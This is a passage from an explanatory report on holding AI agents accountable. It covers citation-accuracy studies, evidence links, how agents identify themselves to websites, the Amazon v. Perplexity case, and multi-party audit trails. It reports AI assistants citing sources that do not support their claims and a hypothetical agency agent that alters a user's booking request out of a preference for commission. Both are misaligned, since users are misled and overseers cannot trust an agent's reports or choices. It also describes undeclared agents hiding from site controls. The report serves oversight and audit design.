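The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse than it would in ordinary use. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" without citing anything from CBC. The EBU acknowledges that the request may have caused this. The broadcasters also had an interest in the results, because they were assessing how AI companies treated their own journalism.

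A Polish organisation that studies newspaper readership repeated the test and presented its results in January 2026. Markowska (2026), who writes for the organisation, reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that the results were similar to those from other countries.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine systems and examined longer research reports as well as ordinary search answers. Their results are as of 27 August 2025. Of the questions, 168 concerned controversial subjects, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135. An AI model split each answer into statements and judged whether each source supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgements.

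Their "citation accuracy" is close to Liu's precision. They also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, whether or not the answer cited them for that statement. The table gives the results for five research agents and for GPT-5's ordinary web search.

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
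| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Reports with longer source lists were not reliably better supported. YouChat's reports listed 57 sources on average but left about two-thirds of them uncited, and three-quarters of the relevant statements had no support.

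The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two people checked 100 of the judgements about support, and their labels correlated only moderately with the AI judge's (0.62). About 15% of the sources had to be excluded because a page was unavailable or behind a paywall. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text.

Perplexity's two scores are also hard to reconcile. Its average report had about 30 statements and six citations, so 58% accuracy means three or four accurate citations. Yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both scores can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the AI judge considered irrelevant to the question.

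These scores are lower than the 74.5% from 2023, but this doesn't show that citations have become worse. The two studies used different questions and judges, and Liu and colleagues gave credit to citations that supported a sentence only in combination. The BBC made a fairer comparison by assessing its own set of answers in two rounds. The share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, but those figures cover accuracy and missing context as well as sourcing.

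The studies show that unsupported citations were common in 2025, but they don't show a clear trend since 2023. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using its 2025 figures in July 2026. AI companies have released several models since those tests, and these may cite their sources more or less accurately than the models tested.

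### Whether readers open the links

Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The figure is self-reported, and those who click may be looking for more to read rather than checking a claim. Even so, it suggests that many users would never discover that a cited source doesn't support the claim.

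Checking every citation would often be impractical. GPT-5's research reports in the DeepTRACE test contained about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations. Checking them at half a minute each would take more than an hour and a half. A sensible reader would check only the claims on which a decision depends, such as the refund rules.

Citations may also lead people to trust an answer without opening the sources. According to a BBC report quoted by the Tow Center, people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a trusted brand such as the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. Reeves (2026) uses a survey to make a related point in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*. News organisations benefit from evidence that their names are valuable, so independent experiments would be more convincing. Researchers could, for instance, show three groups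 the same answer with good citations, irrelevant citations or none, and compare how much each group trusts it.

Long lists of sources might have a similar effect. In the EBU study, Perplexity listed 19 URLs in its answer to a question about an earthquake in Myanmar, but referred to only three of them in the text. Some of the broadcasters who evaluated the answers thought that so many sources could create a false impression of quality, but the study did not test this on readers.

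If most users don't click on citations, an approval request should display the important passage itself, because a user could easily ignore a small citation number after the word "refundable".

### Linking an agent's claims to what it saw

An evidence link applies the same idea to an agent's actions. It connects a statement in an approval request or closing report to the page text or screenshot that the agent had at the time. For the flight, a link might look like this (the values are invented):

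| Part of the link | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | The fare is refundable |
| Passage | "Flexible ticket: changes permitted" |
| Page and time | Fare conditions on the booking site, 14:02:10 |
| Step | Sixth entry in the audit trail, before the agent selected the fare |
| Saved evidence | Text of the page and a screenshot with the passage outlined |

The user could see that the passage mentions changes but not refunds. An investigator could later use the same link to find where the agent probably confused the two.

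The evidence has to match the kind of claim. A fare page can support a price, but "I have booked the ticket" needs a link to the booking reference, and "you approved this purchase" needs a link to the approval request and the user's answer. Evaluators could then score a closing report for recall and precision like any other cited answer, although the user would care far more about some of its statements than others.

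Anthropic's citation feature supports only text, so Claude cannot use it to cite part of an image, or a scanned PDF with no extractable text. A developer whose agent works from screenshots could also supply the page's text, with each line as a separate block, and let Claude cite the line with the refund rules. The feature does not work with Anthropic's Managed Agents service, so a developer who uses that service would have to build the links another way.

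Text extracted from a page can be misleading on its own. If the page shows "Refund" next to a red cross, the text may contain the word without the cross. A screenshot preserves the cross, but it omits anything further down the page and any hidden text that the model received. Saving both would let an investigator compare them. Separate software could mark the cited passage in the screenshot, because a browser can report where each piece of text appears on the screen.

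Post-rationalisation is a particular risk for evidence links. A program that looks for support after the purchase might link the claim to the conditions of a different fare, on a page the agent never opened. Software could prevent this by allowing links only to material the model received before it acted. This would not prove that the agent relied on the passage, but it would exclude passages that cannot have influenced the choice.

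An agent may also treat missing information as evidence. In the EBU study, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A shopping agent could make the same mistake with a fare page that doesn't mention refunds. An overlay should be able to display "The page does not mention refunds" so that the agent doesn't have to attach the claim to the nearest sentence.

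### Pages that change or that others cannot open

A link to the live page may not show the user what the agent saw. By the time the user clicks, the price may have risen or the fare sold out. The search criteria may be stored only in the agent's session, so the same address opens an empty search form. Some pages require a login, and others vary with the visitor's country, device or loyalty membership.

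Similar problems affect ordinary citations. Broadcasters in the EBU study noted that readers can't easily check even a good source if it is behind a paywall. A text fragment also stops highlighting a sentence if the site rewords it, and the user might then assume that the agent invented the quotation. Norway's NRK worried that invented links to its own site could give readers the impression that it had quietly removed an article.

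A saved copy avoids these difficulties if the agent's software makes it when the model receives the page. The copy should include the text and image that the model received, because reloading the page a minute later might show a different fare. Public web archives work poorly for booking pages because they usually visit a page themselves, without the user's login or search, and may receive different content.

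The methods for protecting logs can also show that nobody has altered the copy, but the booking site could still object that the provider's software captured the page incorrectly. If the site keeps dated versions of its fare conditions, those would provide an independent check on the copy.

An overlay can offer both the saved copy and the live link, and clearly show the copy's date. The copy helps users check whether the agent misread the page, and the live link shows whether the conditions have changed since. A difference between the two could have an innocent explanation, such as an update to the site's terms.

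A saved copy of the page can also show what the agent did not read. Many booking sites show the refund rules only after the visitor clicks on "Fare details". If the saved text contains that button but not the rules, and the audit trail records no click on it, an agent that described the ticket as refundable probably had not seen the rules.

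## How a website can tell that an agent is acting and for whom

A booking site could check the agent provider's saved copy of a page against its own log, but that log may not show that an agent took part. When an agent works in the user's logged-in session, the site records every click under the user's account. If the user complains that an agent chose the wrong fare, the site can answer that the fare was selected, the conditions accepted and the payment made through the user's own account.

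Meta's assistant Muse, launched in September 2026, operates a real browser, so a shop sees an ordinary customer session. Meta wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). From 20 September, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions the shoppers had accepted.

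Amazon had evidently found a way to detect Muse. But a site that has to infer an agent's presence from behaviour can mistake a customer whose browser fills in forms automatically for software, or an agent that pauses between clicks for a person.

To attribute an action properly, the site has to know whether software chose it, who runs that software and who authorised the action. The site may receive evidence of only some of these facts.

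| Evidence | Did software choose the action? | Who runs the software? | Who authorised the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login cookie | Unknown | Unknown | Shows only whose account it was |
| User-agent string | Only if the software declares itself | A name that nobody has verified | Unknown |
| Signed web request | Probably | The verified operator | Unknown |
| Access token with an "act" claim | Probably | The agent identified by the token's issuer | The user, within certain permissions |
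| Signed payment mandate | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | The user, for the purchase described |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between the last two columns. A service may be able to identify the agent that sent a request but not tell whether the agent is allowed to make that request for that user. The booking site could verify that a well-known company's agent pressed "Pay" without being able to tell that the user had asked for a refundable ticket.

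### Names that nobody checks

A user-agent string is a label that software sends when it requests a page, usually with the browser's name and version. Websites also use these labels in robots.txt, a public file where they state which pages automated visitors may fetch. According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon's file on 22 September listed 99 agents that were to stay away from the whole site. The list included Google's shopping agent. It did not include Muse, because Meta had not published a user-agent name for it.

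Software can send any label and can ignore robots.txt, so neither the label nor the file enforces anything. Developers also have a reason not to declare their agents, since a shop can refuse an agent by name only if the agent identifies itself.

### Signed web requests

A digital signature can replace the unverified label. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the IETF published in 2024 as RFC 9421, lets software sign chosen parts of a web request. The IETF set up a working group called Web Bot Auth in 2025 to apply this to automated visitors. The basic design works as follows:

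1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory on its own website.
2. Before the agent requests a page, its software lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover, such as the booking site's host name. It adds the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. The software signs all this with the private key. It then sends the signature along with the request, together with the address of the directory.
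4. The booking site gets the public key from the directory and checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The site looks up the operator in its own rules and decides whether to serve the page, limit the agent or refuse it.

The signature covers the host name, so nobody can reuse it to pose as the agent at another site. Someone who copied the whole request could still send it to the booking site again until the signature expired. A one-time number prevents this if the site remembers the numbers it has already seen.

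The signature protects only the listed parts of the request. If the list includes the host name but not the submitted form, a signed request proves that the operator's software contacted the site, but not which fare it selected. RFC 9421 allows a signature to cover a fingerprint of the form, which would make the site's log much more useful in a dispute.

This method suits an agent in a remote browser, because the operator controls the computer and can keep the private key there. OpenAI used it to sign requests from ChatGPT agent, a product it has since withdrawn. The method is harder to use with a browser on the user's own laptop. If every copy of the browser contained the same private key, someone would eventually extract it and use it to impersonate the agent. The operator could give each laptop its own key, but websites could then use the key to recognise the laptop across visits.

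When a user in a shared session takes over a tab from the agent to pay, the browser should stop signing requests as the agent. Otherwise the site would record the user's payment as the agent's action.

RFC 9421 is a finished standard, but a working group's drafts can change. A website that checks signatures still has to decide which operators to trust, because anyone can create a key and a directory. A valid signature from an unknown operator shows only that the request came from the same party as earlier requests signed with that key.

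### Tokens that identify both the user and the agent

The access token that an agent presents to a programming interface can identify both the agent and the user. OAuth, a widely used set of standards for granting one program limited access to another, has supported this since 2020 through token exchange (RFC 8693). Kühlewind and Birkholz list token exchange among the standards their audit architecture would build on.

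For the flight booking, an exchange could take place in these steps:

1. The user signs in and allows the agent to make bookings.
2. The agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server, which is the program that issues access tokens. One represents the user and the other represents the agent.
3. The server checks both tokens and its own rules on whether this agent may act for this user.
4. The server issues a new, signed token for the booking site.
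5. The agent presents the new token with each request. The site checks it and can record both identities in its log.

The content of the new token might look like this (the values are invented):

```
{
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "booking-site.example",
  "scope": "search_fares create_booking",
  "exp": 1791210000,
  "act": { "sub": "flight-agent.example" }
}
```

Each line is a claim, which is a statement by the server that issued the token. The "sub" claim identifies the user, "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" specifies what the agent may do there. The token expires at the time in "exp", here 14:20 UTC on 5 October 2026. The "act" claim identifies the party acting for the user.

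RFC 8693 calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the agent appears to the service as the user. An agent that uses the user's cookie is impersonating the user in this sense, even if it has permission. Windows similarly separates the agent from the user on a single computer when it gives the agent its own account.

If the agent passes the task to another agent, the new token can contain one "act" claim inside another. The outer claim identifies the agent now making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. Under RFC 8693, a service should base its decision on the user and the current agent. Earlier agents are listed for information, so their presence does not mean the service has checked what each was allowed to pass on.

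The standard does not require the "act" claim, so an authorisation server can still issue a token that identifies only the user, which leaves the booking site's log as incomplete as before. The site also has to offer a programming interface and save the claim. Its log entry can be matched to the agent's only if both parties record the same identifier.

A general permission such as "create_booking" also doesn't limit the agent to refundable fares. Kühlewind and Birkholz list another OAuth standard, RFC 9396, which allows more detailed permissions. A booking site could use it to limit a permission to refundable fares under 200 euros, and its server could then refuse the non-refundable 189-euro ticket. But the site would have to design that permission, and the agent would have to request it.

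Surapani and colleagues want services to check authority every time an agent calls a tool instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. They also want a person to be able to trace every consequential action to whoever delegated it, and to contest it afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented systems that reliably did this from end to end and also kept the agent within its delegated authority. The review covers published work, so it may miss systems that companies have not described publicly.

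In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Strata Identity, 28% of respondents said their organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it benefits if companies think they have a problem. The survey also records what employees believe about their systems, and someone who answered "yes" may never have tried to trace an action. The figure concerns agents that organisations run themselves, where one employer may control the accounts and the logs, so it provides little evidence of how often a shop can trace a purchase by a customer's agent.

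### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) concentrates on what the user approved. The company announced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations, among them Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Its main element is the mandate, a digitally signed record of an instruction or approval. For a purchase that the user approves on the spot, the first version worked roughly like this:

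1. The agent records the user's request in an Intent Mandate.
2. The agent finds a product, and the seller returns a cart with the items and the price. The seller signs the cart, which commits it to the offer.
3. The user's device displays the cart. If the user approves, the device signs it, which produces a Cart Mandate.
4. A separate Payment Mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

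A user can also authorise a purchase in advance, for instance of concert tickets that go on sale at night. The user signs the Intent Mandate, which sets a price limit and other conditions, and the agent may later buy something that meets them.

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed web requests to help a seller recognise an agent that Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from April 2025, gives a registered agent a substitute for the user's card number, which the network can tie to that agent and to the user's limits. Both can help establish that a known agent paid with a card its user had made available. AP2 focuses more on proving which purchase the user agreed to.

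An announcement by a large group of companies is a weak sign of adoption. To use a mandate for the flight, the user would need an agent, a booking site and a payment provider that all supported the same scheme at the time of purchase.

### What the mandates would show about the ticket

If all of them supported AP2, the Intent Mandate would show that the user had asked for a refundable ticket, and the Cart Mandate would show what the user approved on the train. Their value as proof would depend on whether each contained the refund terms.

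| Intent Mandate | Cart Mandate | What an investigator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable fare required | Refundable fare | The site sold a ticket that did not match its own signed offer |
| Refundable fare required | Non-refundable fare | The agent proposed the wrong fare, and the user approved it |
| Refundable fare required | No refund terms | The user asked for a refundable fare, but the site's offer is unclear |
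| No refund condition | No refund terms | The user approved a route and a price |

In the last row, nobody encoded the condition that mattered to the user, so software cannot compare the cart with it. Every signature may be valid and every check may succeed even if the cart violates that condition.

The data format can make this worse. In the code that Google published with the first version of AP2, an Intent Mandate has an optional field for requiring refundable items, which defaults to "false". If the agent confuses "refundable" with "changeable" and leaves the field alone, the mandate will indicate that the user did not need a refundable item. An auditor's program would then report that the purchase complied with the request. A blank default would be safer, because the program could report that the user's requirement was unknown.

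The mandate also describes the request in ordinary language. If that description still includes the word "refundable", a person reading it could spot the contradiction. If the agent had shortened it to "economy flight under 200 euros", the user would have to rely on the original conversation, which the agent's provider stores.

The second row is awkward for the user too. A signed cart clearly marked "non-refundable" gives the seller good evidence that the customer saw and accepted the terms. The user may have approved the cart without reading them, as with any confirmation request, but the signature makes that approval harder to dispute.

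### Amazon's case against Perplexity

These techniques work only if agents identify themselves, and the main legal test so far of whether they must is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon in the user's account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, and restrict them to the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet did not identify its agent or keep it to those parts, and that Amazon could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's.

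Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. In November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, Amazon argued that other companies with agents had respected its rules, and that Perplexity had deliberately made Comet's activity look like Google Chrome's. Browsers built on Chrome's open-source code commonly send a label similar to Chrome's, so the resemblance would not prove that Perplexity meant to deceive. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

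Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details without Apple visiting the shop. It argued that the Assistant has no intentions apart from the user's instructions. It also questioned Amazon's motives. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking* quotes Perplexity calling the suit an "exclusionary tactic" to protect Amazon's own AI plans. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's complaint that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

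On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order later that month (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and reversed it on 4 August.

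The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) writes that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. EFF, a digital rights group, had described the system this way in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, and the court quoted the brief.

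Amazon argued that the browser's role should not matter because Perplexity's servers directed each step. It relied on a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to trigger messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity relied on a 2022 case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. The judges found that neither case matched this one. In the Power Ventures case, the court had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook, and the Assistant, unlike the extension, does more than collect data passively.

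They decided that the user accesses Amazon and that the Assistant is the user's tool. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Smith adds that under Amazon's interpretation, prosecutors might be able to charge customers with helping Perplexity break in.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered this too remote from a loss of customers. Amazon's expert listed security risks, but only one example involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

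### What the rulings leave open

The Ninth Circuit ruled on only one element of two anti-hacking laws, on the facts it had. It did not decide that agents may hide, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

But those terms are a contract with the shopper. A customer who uses Muse may be breaking a rule that agents must identify themselves, but only Meta can change what Muse sends, so the customer can comply only if they stop using it. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that acting against users may still be the more appropriate legal remedy, since people are generally liable for what their agents do. Amazon at first suspended customers' accounts, then reversed course.

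Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected its latest attempt on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relied more on contract law than on hacking law.

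The amended case has survived in part. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon may now try to prove those claims, but the ruling does not settle who is right.

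### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Perplexity's strongest practical argument is that a website can easily block an agent that identifies itself. The Ninth Circuit noted that the label Amazon wanted would let it block the Assistant. Amazon launched its own agent products in 2025, so it has a commercial reason to keep competitors away from its customers. A shop could admit only its own agent, or those of companies that pay for access, and customers would lose an independent way to compare prices.

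Amazon answers that a seller should be able to choose its partners. Constantin reports that Amazon compares agents that buy things for customers to food delivery apps. In Amazon's view, these agents should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Muse only partly, because a delivery app lists restaurants and takes orders from the public, while Muse works in one customer's account on that customer's instructions, somewhat like an assistant who has borrowed the customer's login.

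A law could require agents to identify themselves while limiting the grounds on which a site may refuse them, for example to security problems and excessive traffic. Competition authorities could then check whether a dominant shop was refusing rival agents on false grounds. Without such limits, an identification requirement would mostly disadvantage the developers who complied, because sites could recognize their agents and block them.

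There is also a case for letting agents browse anonymously, since people can read most public webpages without saying who they are or what software they use. A signature that identifies a large operator reveals little about any one user, since thousands of others use the same agent. But someone who runs an open-source agent at home is their own operator, so a stable key could link all their visits, even to sites where they never log in. Sites that refused unsigned visitors could also shut out small developers who aren't listed in any directory.

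These objections are much weaker once the user logs in or pays. The booking site already has the passenger's name and card details, so the user loses little privacy if it also learns that software filled in the form. One compromise would let agents read public pages without identifying themselves but require identification for actions in an account, especially purchases. An operator would not have to give each user a permanent identifier to confirm that an agent was acting.

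A site might still misuse this information by showing agents higher prices or hiding its cheapest offers from them, which would give users another reason to keep a copy of the page.

Compulsory identification would not stop criminals, who can ignore the rule. Its supporters can reply that it would make honest agents easier to recognise, so sites could concentrate on the rest. This works only if sites do not treat every unidentified visitor as an attacker. Some people use screen readers or other software that operates a browser in unusual ways, and a shop that mistook them for undeclared agents would lock out legitimate customers.

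## Joining the records of several services

A website that recognises an agent can note this in its log, but the log covers only the website's own part of the task. A flight booking may involve the company that runs the user's agent, a booking agency, an airline and a bank. Each keeps records for its own purposes, and none has to show them to the others unless a contract or a law requires it. The table gives an invented example.

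| Party | Its name for the purchase | What it logs | How long it keeps the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the user's agent | Conversation c-5518 | The user's instruction and the agent's messages | Until the user deletes it |
| Booking agency | Request 20931 | The fares it searched and the order it placed | 90 days |
| Airline | Booking KX4T7Q | The ticket and its conditions | Two years |
| Bank | Card transaction 8830-117 | The amount, the time and the payee | Seven years |

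If the user buys the ticket in October and discovers a mistake at the airport in February, the agency's log is gone. Even in October, someone with all four logs would have to work out which entries belong together. The amount and time would probably be enough to match the airline's entry with the bank's, but they would help much less with the agency's log if its agent had sent the airline dozens of similar requests in the same minute.

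*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) treats missing logs, and logs separated from the output they describe, as normal when companies deploy agents. An audit that works only with one complete, central log would therefore fail for most tasks that span several companies.

### Records from every party

Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT have proposed an audit architecture meant to join the records of several services. Version 01 of their individual Internet-Draft appeared on 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027.

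A draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz proposes that each party record its own conduct. The user's side records what the user asked for and approved, the agent records its decisions and actions, and the service records what it did in response. The service should log each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. The draft proposes four types of record.

| Type | What it captures | Example |
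|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, answers, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Action | An operation on a system, at the point where it took effect | The airline issues a ticket |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, with its limits | The user's agent lets the agency's agent make a booking |
| Authorization transition | A change in what a party may do | The user raises the spending limit |

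Auditors need the authorization transition records because permissions can change during a task. Suppose the user withdraws permission at 14:04 and the agent pays at 14:05. The payment looks normal in a log of actions alone, but an auditor who puts the actions and permission changes in time order can see that the agent no longer had authority to pay.

The draft is not quite consistent about who writes the action records. In one passage, the agent writes them and services write separate "service records". The later list of four types includes no service record, and there action records come from the boundary where the action took effect, which would usually be the service. This matters in a dispute because the agent's record shows what the agent believes it ordered, while the airline's record shows the order it received.

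### The audit context

The parties can join their records only if they use common identifiers. Each request therefore carries an audit context, a small set of data that the receiving party copies into its own records:

- a trace ID for the whole task and a parent ID for the previous record, much as in OpenTelemetry's spans
- the party that is acting, and the party it is acting for
- the delegation chain, which lists the parties through which authority has passed
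- the permissions in force at the time.

A program can send the context in the headers of a web request (lines of information that accompany the request) or inside the agent's access token. An auditor can join the records afterwards, so no central system has to monitor the task.

The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for passing trace identifiers between services could serve as a basis for joining these records. But it would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz have not yet written the formats, which they list as possible work for the IETF, and the field names in their examples are placeholders. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting session, sets aside 45 minutes to discuss the charter of a proposed working group. It lists OpenTelemetry as a project that might implement the work,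 marked "TBD".

### Three agents and the wrong ticket

One of the draft's use cases is a flight booking with three agents. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel, and doesn't know which of the three agents to blame or whom to ask for a refund.

Kühlewind and Birkholz do not write out the records for this case, so the ones below are invented. All carry the trace ID "trip-77".

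| Record | Parent | Written by | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | None | User's device | Interaction | User asks for a cheap economy flight to Lisbon that can be cancelled |
| R2 | R1 | User's device | Authorization transition | User's agent may book one flight and spend up to 700 euros |
| R3 | R2 | User's agent | Delegation | Agency's agent may book: economy, cancellable, lowest price |
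| R4 | R3 | Agency's agent | Interaction | Request received: economy, cancellable, lowest price |
| R5 | R4 | Agency's agent | Delegation | Airline's agent may book: business, any conditions, lowest price |
| R6 | R5 | Airline's agent | Interaction | Request received: business, any conditions, lowest price |
| R7 | R6 | Airline's booking system | Action | Non-cancellable business-class ticket issued for 640 euros |

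R5 shows that the agency's agent was at fault. The agent received a request for a cancellable economy ticket (R4) but asked the airline for business class under any conditions. The airline's ticket was wrong, but it matched the agency's order.

An auditor who checked only permissions would have found nothing wrong, because the agent was allowed to book one flight for up to 700 euros and the ticket cost 640. The user's actual wish appears only in the interaction record, R1, which is why the draft proposes linking records of intent to records of permission and action.

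If R3 had already contained "business", the user's agent would have made the mistake. If R5 and R6 had both contained "economy", the airline would have made it. The case is harder if R5 contains "economy" and R6 contains "business", because the agency and the airline then disagree about what the agency sent. They would need the message itself, ideally with the agency's digital signature.

Whether R5 can settle anything depends on how much detail it holds. In the format of the draft's own example of a delegation record, it might look like this:

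```
{
  "event_id": "R5",
  "trace_id": "trip-77",
  "parent_id": "R4",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T14:05:31Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent" },
  "scope": ["create_booking"],
  "constraints": {
    "expires_at": "2026-10-05T14:35:00Z",
    "cabin": "business",
    "cancellable": "any"
  }
}
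```

The draft's example has only an expiry time under "constraints". Without the two lines added here for the cabin and cancellation terms, R5 would show only that the agency's agent had asked the airline's agent to book something, and the investigation would end there. The travel industry would have to agree on such fields, since a general standard for auditing agents is unlikely to define cabin classes.

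R5 also doesn't show why the agency's agent changed the request. The airline might have run out of economy seats, in which case the agency's agent should have asked the user's agent before ordering something else. A record of an earlier conversation between the agency and the airline could show whether the seats had run out.

### When one party's records are missing

The three companies and the user each hold part of the trail. The next table removes one party's records at a time.

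| Missing records | What an auditor can still establish | What the auditor can no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| User's (R1 and R2) | The agency's agent turned an economy request into a business-class request | Whether the user's agent passed on the user's wishes correctly, and whether it had permission to spend 640 euros |
| User's agent's (R3) | The user wanted economy, and the agency's agent received a request for economy | Exactly what authority the user's agent passed on |
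| Agency's (R4 and R5) | A request for economy went to the agency, and the airline recorded a request for business class | Whether the agency's agent changed the request or the airline's agent recorded it wrongly |
| Airline's (R6 and R7) | The agency's agent asked for business class | Whether that request arrived unchanged, and whether the airline's system made a further mistake |

Losing R3 does little harm here because R4 is evidence against the agency that wrote it, and the agency is unlikely to invent a record showing that it received the right instructions. If R4 contained "business" instead, it would excuse the agency, and without R3 nobody could tell whether the user's agent had sent the wrong request or the agency had falsified its log.

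Losing the agency's records does the most damage, and the agency has the most to gain from losing them. The parent ID helps a little, because R6 lists R5 as the record before it, so the auditor knows that R5 should exist and can ask the agency for it. A contract between the companies could also require any company that can't produce its record of a handover to pay for the mistake, which would remove the advantage of losing the record.

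The trail can also break when no records are lost. If the agency's agent doesn't pass on "trip-77", the airline will probably start a new trace with its own ID. An auditor then has to match the two halves of the trail by time, price and route, as in the case without a shared identifier.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an arrangement that would make records harder to lose. Each agent keeps its own store of records and sends copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. The airline would then hold a copy of R5, so the agency couldn't replace it unnoticed. The draft warns that this places more trust in each company than an independent store would, because the companies run the stores themselves. It allows the two methods to be combined.

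### What the architecture cannot solve

One of the three problems the draft excludes is a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. If the airline writes neither R6 nor R7, no identifier can replace the missing records, although the agency's records and the ticket would still be evidence.

The architecture also cannot help if the operators of all the roles collude, because they could write seven false records that agree with each other. Attestation and transparency logs would not expose this if their operators took part too. Such collusion seems unlikely in an ordinary ticket dispute, because the agency and the airline would each prefer the other to pay. It is a more serious concern where one company runs the agent, the booking service and the log.

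The third exclusion is the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its user intends. Suppose the agency's agent prefers business-class tickets because they earn a higher commission. Even if every party kept accurate records, the user would still get the wrong ticket. The records would only make the preference easier to find, especially if an auditor could compare hundreds of bookings. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the architecture for use after an agent has acted, and leave open whether the same records could help stop an agent while it works.

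### Recovering authorship from the text alone

When the logs are missing, the text that the agents wrote may survive. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, a method that puts evidence of authorship into the text itself.

A language model writes one token at a time, and chooses each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. In this method, every agent has a secret key that slightly shifts those probabilities. A reader notices nothing, but the agent's choices follow a faint statistical pattern. An auditor with a registry of all the keys can then analyse the text in four steps:

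1. Software scores each token against each agent's key.
2. It averages the scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, because a single token reveals very little.
3. It looks for points where the best-matching agent changes, and divides the text there.
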